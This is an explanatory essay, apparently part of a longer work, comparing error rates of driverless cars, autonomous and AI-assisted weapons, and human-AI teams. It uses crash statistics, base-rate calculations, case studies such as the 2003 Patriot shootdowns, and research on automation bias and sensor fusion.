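Human drivers and driverless vehicles differ most clearly in rear-end collisions. When two human drivers collide this way, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle only 0.12 times as often as they were struck. Jang considered whether abrupt braking might provoke these crashes but found no sign of it in how the vehicles were moving. IIHS also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although that estimate is compatible with no difference.

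The mix of crashes can change without any new types of error. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 169 rear-end injury crashes and 404 at intersections, but they were in 88 and 15. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth at the human rate, because the other types fell more than rear-end crashes did.

Much of the difference comes from human errors that the cars do not make. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh says that Waymo's cars do not get drunk or distracted and "have never run off the road into trees". The crash data support the claim that machines and people fail differently, but mostly because the machines avoid familiar human failures.

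These figures can omit failures that might be peculiar to machines, so a low crash rate is compatible with a run of strange incidents. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they would not include a collision in a freeway construction zone. The car that the flood carried away was empty, so it had no occupants to injure.

### How many miles are enough?

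Deaths are the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure, because they are rare per mile. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r. The probability of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet with a fatal crash rate of r per mile has a 5% chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash, then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash would be more than 95%. So if a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, we can rule out any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence.

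According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US has had about 1.1 to 1.4 traffic deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that it is no worse than this, a fleet would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a death. On the city roads that IIHS studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is not interchangeable with the national one because it counts vehicles instead of deaths. It is the better match for Waymo's cars, and it lowers the requirement to 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

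Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS examined, but that is too few miles to show whether its fatal crashes are rarer than those of human drivers. The upper limit on its fatal crash rate is 3 / 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of driving those miles without a fatal crash.

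Each fatal crash raises the number of miles needed. The upper limit becomes 4.7/n with one fatal crash and 6.3/n with two. At the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, we would expect about 6 fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one, the upper limit would be 1.7, below the human rate, and with two it would be 2.3, just above it. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result.

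Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. If a fleet's fatal crash rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need to drive roughly 3 billion miles before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Serious injuries are about ten times as common as fatal crashes, so researchers can learn from them sooner. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark predicts, a reduction of 95%. That leaves about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Waymo's fatality rate could still be worse than the human rate if the few remaining crashes are unusually deadly, but that would be surprising.

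The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo adds up miles from all versions of its software, but a new version in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take 34 weeks to drive 136 million miles, and would probably be running different software by then. Miles driven on older versions are still useful evidence if updates change little, but they cannot rule out a new fault.

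### Safer on average and worse in places

An average can hide a serious weakness if the conditions that expose it are rare. In this invented example, driverless cars crash much less than people on ordinary roads but five times as often in some unusual condition, such as a flooded street:

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 4 | 1.2 |
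| Unusual condition | 20 | 100 |
| Overall, if 0.1% of miles are unusual | 4.02 | 1.30 |
| Overall, if 5% of miles are unusual | 4.80 | 6.14 |

In the first city, the driverless cars are 68% safer overall, the same difference that IIHS found. A passenger there would be right to prefer one on an average day but avoid it in a flood. In the second city, the same cars with the same software are more dangerous than human drivers. This is why Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where Waymo expands next. They found a rate in Austin 3% above the human one, but this early figure settles little because it is based on two crashes.

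The formula 3/n also works for particular conditions if n counts encounters instead of miles. A car that has stopped properly for 300 school buses in a row probably fails at fewer than 1% of them. Miles on empty roads don't count toward the 300. Companies can therefore learn about a known weakness fairly quickly by testing it directly, but they have only the overall mileage for conditions that nobody has thought of.

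Even a detailed crash report may not show whether a person would have done better. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the regulator, NHTSA, opened a case titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The fair comparison is with an attentive driver at the same speed, and the answer depends on when the child came into view and how soon the car braked. It also depends on whether that driver would have been going more slowly near a school.

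Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human errors. But the test included only crashes that people had failed to avoid, so it could not reveal situations that people handle well and the software does not. To look for such situations, researchers could put ordinary drivers in a simulator with the flooded road in San Antonio or the coned-off lane in the Bay Area, and count how many drive on.

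## Targeting: trials, combat reports and inquiries

Researchers can calculate road crashes per mile driven, but they can't calculate an equivalent error rate for weapons from public records, because armies rarely disclose how many objects a system examined, how many it attacked and what those objects turned out to be. The evidence on targeting consists of a few trials, some official inquiries and press reports from ongoing wars.

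### Who chooses the target

A target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that marks a target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it can include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Software scores how well the sensor data fits the profile and acts when the score passes a threshold.

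The importance of that score depends on who picks the target. In what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, a pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on a screen. Tracking software then steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russian and Ukrainian forces both do this routinely, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Because a person has already recognised the target, the software's main possible error is in tracking it, for instance when another vehicle passes in front.

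Decision-support software suggests targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Journalists have reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. A landmine is a crude example. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that circles over an area until it finds a radar with a matching signature, then attacks it. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The people who launch it know the area and the type of target, but not which radar it will hit.

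The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects its own targets. But a drone that tracks a target chosen by its pilot can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own, so a video of a drone hitting a tank does not show whether the pilot or the drone selected the tank.

### What a matching profile leaves open

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. Tanks and warships qualify by their nature. A hotel may qualify, but only while troops are using it.

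The ICRC uses utility trucks to illustrate the difficulty. Enemy soldiers and fleeing civilians may drive trucks of the same shape, so a profile based on shape, heat and speed fits both. If the only difference is who is on board, a more accurate classifier would not help, because the sensor data may not show this. A soldier with the same picture could not tell the trucks apart either, but might hold fire and ask over the radio where the truck had come from.

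People's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands is protected from attack, but in sensor data those movements may look much like the start of an attack. Wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise, because they may lie unconscious or gesture wildly from pain. Better labelling would not settle every case, because governments disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

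Engineers could train a detector to recognize raised hands or motionless bodies, and a weapon that held fire when it detected them would spare some people whom a simpler weapon would kill. The ICRC replies that nobody can list every sign that a person is protected from attack, so a target profile will always leave some out. It therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Lawyers also disagree about when somebody has to check the target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for the Lieber Institute, the law professor Aurel Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. Sari points out that deciding rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether a detected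 object is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

According to the ICRC, before activating a weapon, users must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful. Sari counters that at this point they have no particular object to check. If only people may make legal judgments, and they must make them before the weapon has found anything, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

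Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that arise after a weapon is activated. The weapon could refer the decision back to an operator, but this is slow and may be impossible without a radio link. It could make the decision itself, but experts widely agree that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or engineers could program it to break off any attack that would put civilians or their property at risk, which would make it less useful to an army. This last option still depends on recognition, because the weapon will not break off if it fails to detect the civilians.

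If Sari is right, the match score is part of the legal check, and the weapon's error rate matters legally as well as technically. In the ICRC's view, users must restrict where and when the weapon operates until almost no unlawful strike is possible. Under either view, someone has to know how often the profile will match the wrong thing.

### Twenty launchers among ten thousand vehicles

That depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose that software searches a region with 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are missile launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other vehicles:

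true reports = 0.95 × 20 = 19

false reports = 0.01 × 9,980 = 99.8, or about 100

Only 19 of about 119 reports (16%) are right, even though the software has classified 99% of the vehicles correctly. A program that never reported a launcher would classify 99.8% correctly, because it would be wrong about only 20 vehicles.

A higher threshold reduces the false reports but misses more launchers. A smaller search area can also reduce them, without any change to the software:

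| | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Same region, higher threshold (80% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 20 launchers among 200 vehicles at a military base | 19 | 2 | 91% |

This is a mathematical reason to limit autonomous weapons to small areas and short periods. An error rate that is tolerable on a base may be disastrous in a city, where false reports are also more likely to involve civilian vehicles.

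A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 18 of the 19 launchers and only 1 of the 100 other vehicles. But a lorry with a long tube on its back may fool two sensors for the same reason. If half of the false reports came from such vehicles and always passed the second check, about 50 would remain.

An analyst who detected 95% of launchers and misidentified 1% of other vehicles as launchers would produce the same list. But software can examine 10,000 vehicles in an afternoon, which no analyst could do. Automation therefore makes it practical to search for very rare targets, and in such searches most of the targets that even a good recogniser reports are false.

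### Recognisers under test

The best-known public example of a military recognition system failing a test dates from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, but its accuracy was about 25% with data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above.

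The program's confidence, which was 90%, worried Simpson more. If that figure was typical of its answers, a confidence threshold of 80% would have accepted most of the wrong ones. Simpson blamed the training data. Such data is hard to improve because few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, as developers of driverless cars can with pedestrians.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed in this test along with the viewing angle, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from the angle, although people often cite it as evidence of what a new angle can do. A general's short account of an experimental program also does not give an error rate for weapons in service. The test is still a clear case of distribution shift making a system badly overconfident.

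Researchers have examined radar recognisers in more detail. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects along its path, and it works at night and through cloud. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a collection of radar pictures of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. Its standard test has ten types of vehicle, so guessing would score about 10%.

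Classifiers' scores on this test reveal little about how they identify the vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. One team trained a network only on clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicles, and it still identified the vehicle type more than 40% of the time. Another team's classifier was 98% accurate on the full pictures. Its accuracy fell to 27% when the researchers hid the vehicle and to 33% when they removed the clutter, so it depended on the background almost as much as on the vehicle.

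The cause resembles the earlier example of buses on residential streets. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces it to the collection, in which the ground's texture and its brightness relative to the vehicle correlate with the vehicle type.

Removing the clutter probably exaggerates the problem, because the network has never seen a vehicle on a blank background and may fail partly for that reason. Swapping in clutter from another picture is a fairer test, and accuracy then fell to between 50% and 60%. The vehicles alone contain enough information for good recognition. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), a model trained only on the vehicles did significantly better than one trained on the full pictures.

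These experiments show that a score of 98% on MSTAR is poor evidence that a classifier would recognise a tank in a new landscape. Radar-guided weapons in service may not have the same fault, because most of the experiments used small networks and a manufacturer could avoid the problem by training on more varied pictures.

In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry says that a person decides whether to use the technology. Passing shows that a drone can find and follow a vehicle that is there. To measure false alarms, the testers would also have to fly the drone over roads with only tractors and buses on them.

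The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and September. This shows how quickly the technology is spreading, but not what share of strikes succeed. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose target-lock module costs from $150, says its module makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit. Hitting the chosen vehicle more often would reduce some accidental harm, but it would not correct a pilot's mistake about what the vehicle was.

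### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The most thorough public inquiries into targeting errors concern an older system that did not learn from examples. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, investigators found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought the missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

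A Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. The electronic identification that should have marked the Tornado as friendly also failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to contact headquarters by radio through another battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

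Somebody who could see the Tornado would hardly have mistaken it for a missile. The crew saw only a radar track with the computer's label, and they had little other information to check it against. The computer mislabelled the aircraft, but people had written the classification rules and sent the battery into action without its equipment.

Real targets were rare, which made such errors more likely. The Patriots were set up for the heavy missile attacks that planners had expected. A US Defense Science Board task force counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriots might have had to stop, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights, nearly all of them friendly. If the batteries had seen every flight and mistaken one in a thousand for a missile, they would have had 41 false alarms and at most nine real attacks.

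In another incident during the war, a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved without independently examining the available information, and the pilot died.

The US Army later changed its rules so that operators now have to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually. They usually leave the system in automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This protects an aircraft that the computer has recognised as an aircraft. But because the rule relies on the computer's classification, it would not by itself have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, which the computer had classified as missiles.

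### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Hindustan Times, operators had launched it and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drone then chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

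The physical evidence is unusually good for a war zone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two of them contained an Nvidia minicomputer whose data the Russian developers had not encrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified what it should attack.

But the account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering. The code shows what the software could look for, but not which object it had selected in the last seconds, which explains the "most likely".

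The deaths do not seem to have resulted from a recognition error. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached its target. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly but steered badly, as a human pilot might also have done. If so, better recognition would not have saved the three people who died.

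A direct hit on the tanks would not have shown that the attack was lawful either. A profile for propane tanks does not distinguish a military fuel depot from a civilian petrol station. The people who sent the drone had to make that judgment, and its software could have worked perfectly even if they judged wrongly.

As of August 2026, there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Such a case might be hard to confirm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack.

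### When soldiers choose the wrong target

Human targeting errors can occur without unusual circumstances. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one from August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos's snipers, who had powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

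All three sources supported the same wrong conclusion, but they may not have been independent. The intercepts had led everyone to expect an attack, smoke was drifting along the ridge, and people who expect to see an enemy are more likely to interpret an ambiguous movement as one. This resembles the vehicle that fools both sensors, except that here the shared factor was the observers' expectation.

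Other errors arise before anyone looks at the target. Reports on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 attributed the error to human decisions and data. A perfect recogniser on the weapon would not prevent such an error if people had already given it the wrong building to hit.

These cases show that people with good equipment and training misidentify targets, but they don't show how often. Nobody knows how many times Ramos's platoon, or any other, correctly held its fire. The same count is missing for the autonomous weapons, so comparing incidents cannot show whether people or the weapons make this mistake more often.

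### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

Even if a drone recognizes threats no better than a soldier, it can risk waiting for a clearer view, because losing it costs only money, whereas a soldier who waits may die. Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot incidents for the US Center for Naval Analyses, argues that armies should use this "tactical patience" and let machines move closer to establish whether a threat is real. In the launcher example, patience would correspond to the higher threshold, which finds fewer launchers but produces far fewer false reports.

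Software also doesn't tire after twenty hours of fighting, and it can combine more sensor data than a platoon leader under fire. Ramos concedes that a system that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a US Army officer said AI help with identifying targets in a simulated fight improved accuracy and cut decision time from as much as five hours to one. This result supports using software alongside people, but it provides little evidence about a weapon acting alone.

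Developers argue that self-targeting drones can identify targets more precisely than a remote pilot in battle, according to the International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This is plausible when jamming blurs the pilot's video, because the drone's own computer still receives the camera's full image. Russia told other governments in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia gave no figures with this statement, and it uses self-targeting drones itself.

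Critics can accept Lewis's argument and still doubt that armies will build machines that wait before firing. The Patriots fired quickly because their users wanted protection against fast missiles. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio link for getting advice, and a small drone with little fuel cannot wait long for a better view. Jamming is a main reason for making drones autonomous, so they will often be out of contact when a second opinion would help most.

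Enemies also try to make recognition fail by using camouflage and decoys and interfering with sensors, and they could use adversarial examples. The ICRC concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. People fall for decoys too, but a trick that works on one drone may work on every other drone with the same software.

Ramos has a different objection, that close combat on the ground requires judgment about intentions. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He is right that recognising a child crouching by a road does not settle whether the child is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. But his own error shows that people can misjudge intentions too, so his argument needs evidence that they do so less often than machines. The sky also seems less simple than he suggests, since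 in the Patriot cases two friendly jets were mistaken for missiles and shot down.

The claim that machines would make fewer errors is most credible for targets with a distinctive signature in places without civilians, such as warships at sea or air-defence radars. It is weakest for trucks and people, because a correctly identified truck or person may still be an unlawful target. The 3/n calculation from road safety could give an upper limit on the error rate if an army published how many civilian vehicles its weapon had examined and not attacked. A direct comparison would require soldiers and software to judge the same scenes, including decoys, civilians and people surrendering. No army appears to have published such a comparison.

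### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 they nearly agreed on a text that explicitly required reliable recognition, but then removed the requirement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the group of government experts preparing the rules, proposed limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. It also called for realistic testing and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

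By August 2026, the draft also required the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But negotiators had dropped an earlier provision restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the provision restored because, without it, an autonomous weapon could attack a bus that had carried soldiers earlier but now carried civilians.

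The experts adopted their final, non-binding text overnight on 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The group's chair said that the text still requires human judgment and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Users cannot anticipate those effects without some idea of how often the weapon errs, so the text may still implicitly require part of what was removed.

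Even the stronger version set no maximum error rate. "Adequately reliable" could have meant one false alarm in a hundred vehicles or one in a million, and the launcher example shows that the acceptable rate depends on where the weapon operates. Including those words would still have given a government's lawyers a reason to ask the manufacturer for the weapon's error rate.

The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference set no standard of reliability and no binding limits on targets, areas or times. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.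 The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Software that only suggests targets falls outside these talks, because the experts' text concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that governments should stop basing target recommendations on AI until rules cover this too. The rare-target problem gives their concern some support, since a list on which five reports in six are wrong is just as misleading when a person gives the order to fire.

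## Combining people, models and sensors

Armies rely on operators to catch mistakes in software-generated target lists. Car makers similarly add a lidar to a camera, or a second neural network to the first. How much this helps depends on how accurate each person, model or sensor is and how often both fail on the same cases.

### How much a second observer helps

Suppose that two observers each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their errors overlap more than chance predicts, the figure is higher. As Klein and colleagues proved, error consistency (κ) between equally accurate observers is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other. When the first observer misses a pedestrian, the second either copies the miss, with probability κ, or works independently and misses with probability e:

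P(both miss) = e × (κ + (1 − κ) × e) = e² + κ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 0.05 and κ = 0.4, the pair misses 0.0025 + 0.019 = 2.15% of pedestrians. The second observer still catches more than half of the first one's misses, but the pair misses over eight times as many pedestrians as it would if the errors were independent.

The pair gets this benefit only if the car brakes when either observer reports a pedestrian, and then it also brakes for either one's false alarms. Suppose that each raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that the false alarms overlap as much as the misses do:

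| | Misses, κ = 0 | Misses, κ = 0.4 | False alarms, κ = 0 | False alarms, κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Act if either reports | 0.25% | 2.15% | 1.99% | 1.59% |
| Act only if both report | 9.75% | 7.85% | 0.01% | 0.41% |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that requiring two reports to agree can be more accurate when the object being sought is rare, and acting on either report can be more accurate when it is common. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A weapon searching for 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles should require agreement, while a car near a school has good reason to brake on either report.

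A third observer allows a majority vote. If the observers' errors are independent, at least two of the three miss a pedestrian 0.73% of the time and raise a false alarm 0.03% of the time, so the vote reduces both kinds of error.

When two steps must both succeed, such as detection and then tracking, it is better for their errors to overlap. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which each step fails 5% of the time. Correlation between the failures lowered the chance that at least one step failed from 9.75% to 8.33%, but raised the chance that both failed from 0.25% to 1.67%.

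### A person and a machine

A person and a machine working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although they should make good partners if their errors differ. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which the combination beat both members in only 30% of cases and on average did slightly worse than the better one.

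Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were better than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's answers. If clinicians keep every answer they share with the AI, achieving this depends on how they settle disagreements. They must be right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer and when they switch to the AI's.

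In one study, radiologists working alone read knee scans correctly 76% of the time, and an AI did so 80% of the time. At least one of them was right in 95% of the decisions, because their errors hardly overlapped (κ was about 0.04). Yet only 77% of the final decisions were correct. When only the AI was right, the radiologists adopted its answer in 46 of 284 cases. The AI was simulated, which may be why its errors were so unlike the radiologists'.

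Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians rejected correct AI advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice in all four studies where the clinician and AI together failed to outperform the better of the two. This points to a different problem from the one the researchers suggest, which is that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In a study of bowel lesions that used a real AI system, endoscopists adopted the AI's answer in 77% of the cases where only the AI was right. Together they scored 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

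A fixed rule can sometimes choose between human and machine answers better than a person can. Guo and colleagues combined answers from 145 people and 20 image classifiers in pairs, taking the more confident member's answer after weighting each member's confidence by how well it tracked correctness. Pairs whose errors were only weakly correlated gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while the others gained almost nothing. The experiment did not require anyone to decide under pressure whether to believe the machine.

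*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured automation bias in a simulated military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it from an AI system and some wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with wrong AI advice, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8% for 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

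Training may explain the difference, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure appears to include cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer, which makes it hard to interpret.

Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

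In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on experts working with and without AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

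The result was less favourable when the experts only had to be on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. After seeing the AI's estimate, they corrected 29 wrong judgments but abandoned 38 right ones, or 7% of all 560 judgments. They abandoned right judgments equally often with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors averaged 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. Each average is based on only 19 cases.

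Automation bias does not always occur. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence for it was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers made judgments in which they had no stake.

A person who only supervises has a harder job. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot shoot-downs, is quoted by Brookings as saying that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation and stepping in. ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that the law guarantee an operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation.

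Giving operators some minimum time is sensible, but it would not have prevented an accident like the Patriot's. ARI's proposal exempts urgent defensive systems, and the Patriot crew's main problem was that they had little to look at besides the computer's label. More time helps an operator who can examine the camera picture or question another observer.

### A camera with lidar or radar

Engineers can combine sensor data at different stages. In early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their results. Many current designs fall between the two. Separate networks turn the camera and lidar data into maps of features seen from above, and another network merges the maps.

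Merging sensor data before any detector makes a yes-or-no decision preserves weak evidence. Suppose 10% of the objects at some spot are pedestrians, so the odds are 1 to 9. A blurred camera image raises the probability to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which is a sixfold increase. A few lidar points alone would also raise it to 40%. With a threshold of 50%, neither detector reports a pedestrian, so merging their decisions doesn't produce a detection either. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds by 36, to 4 to 1, or 80%. Late fusion can also achieve this if the detectors pass on probabilities instead of decisions.

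Late fusion has an advantage in testing because engineers can measure each detector's misses separately and see which one failed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) note in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* that a single network that takes input from all the sensors has to be tested as a whole.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how far camera and lidar errors overlap. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects:

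| | All distances | Within 10 metres | Beyond 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 37.8% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| Camera only | 8.6% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Lidar only | 22.4% | 13.5% | 18.8% |
| Neither | 31.2% | 5.2% | 58.3% |

The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 21.3% of the objects, but both missed 31.2%, which gives a κ of about 0.39. Much of this overlap comes from distance, which makes objects harder for both sensors to detect. Within 10 metres, κ was only about 0.16, so the sensors complement each other best at close range, where detecting an object is most urgent.

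The type of object also matters. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of the trucks, probably because a small cone reflects few laser pulses. These results depend on the two detectors that Cao and colleagues chose, and better ones would miss fewer objects.

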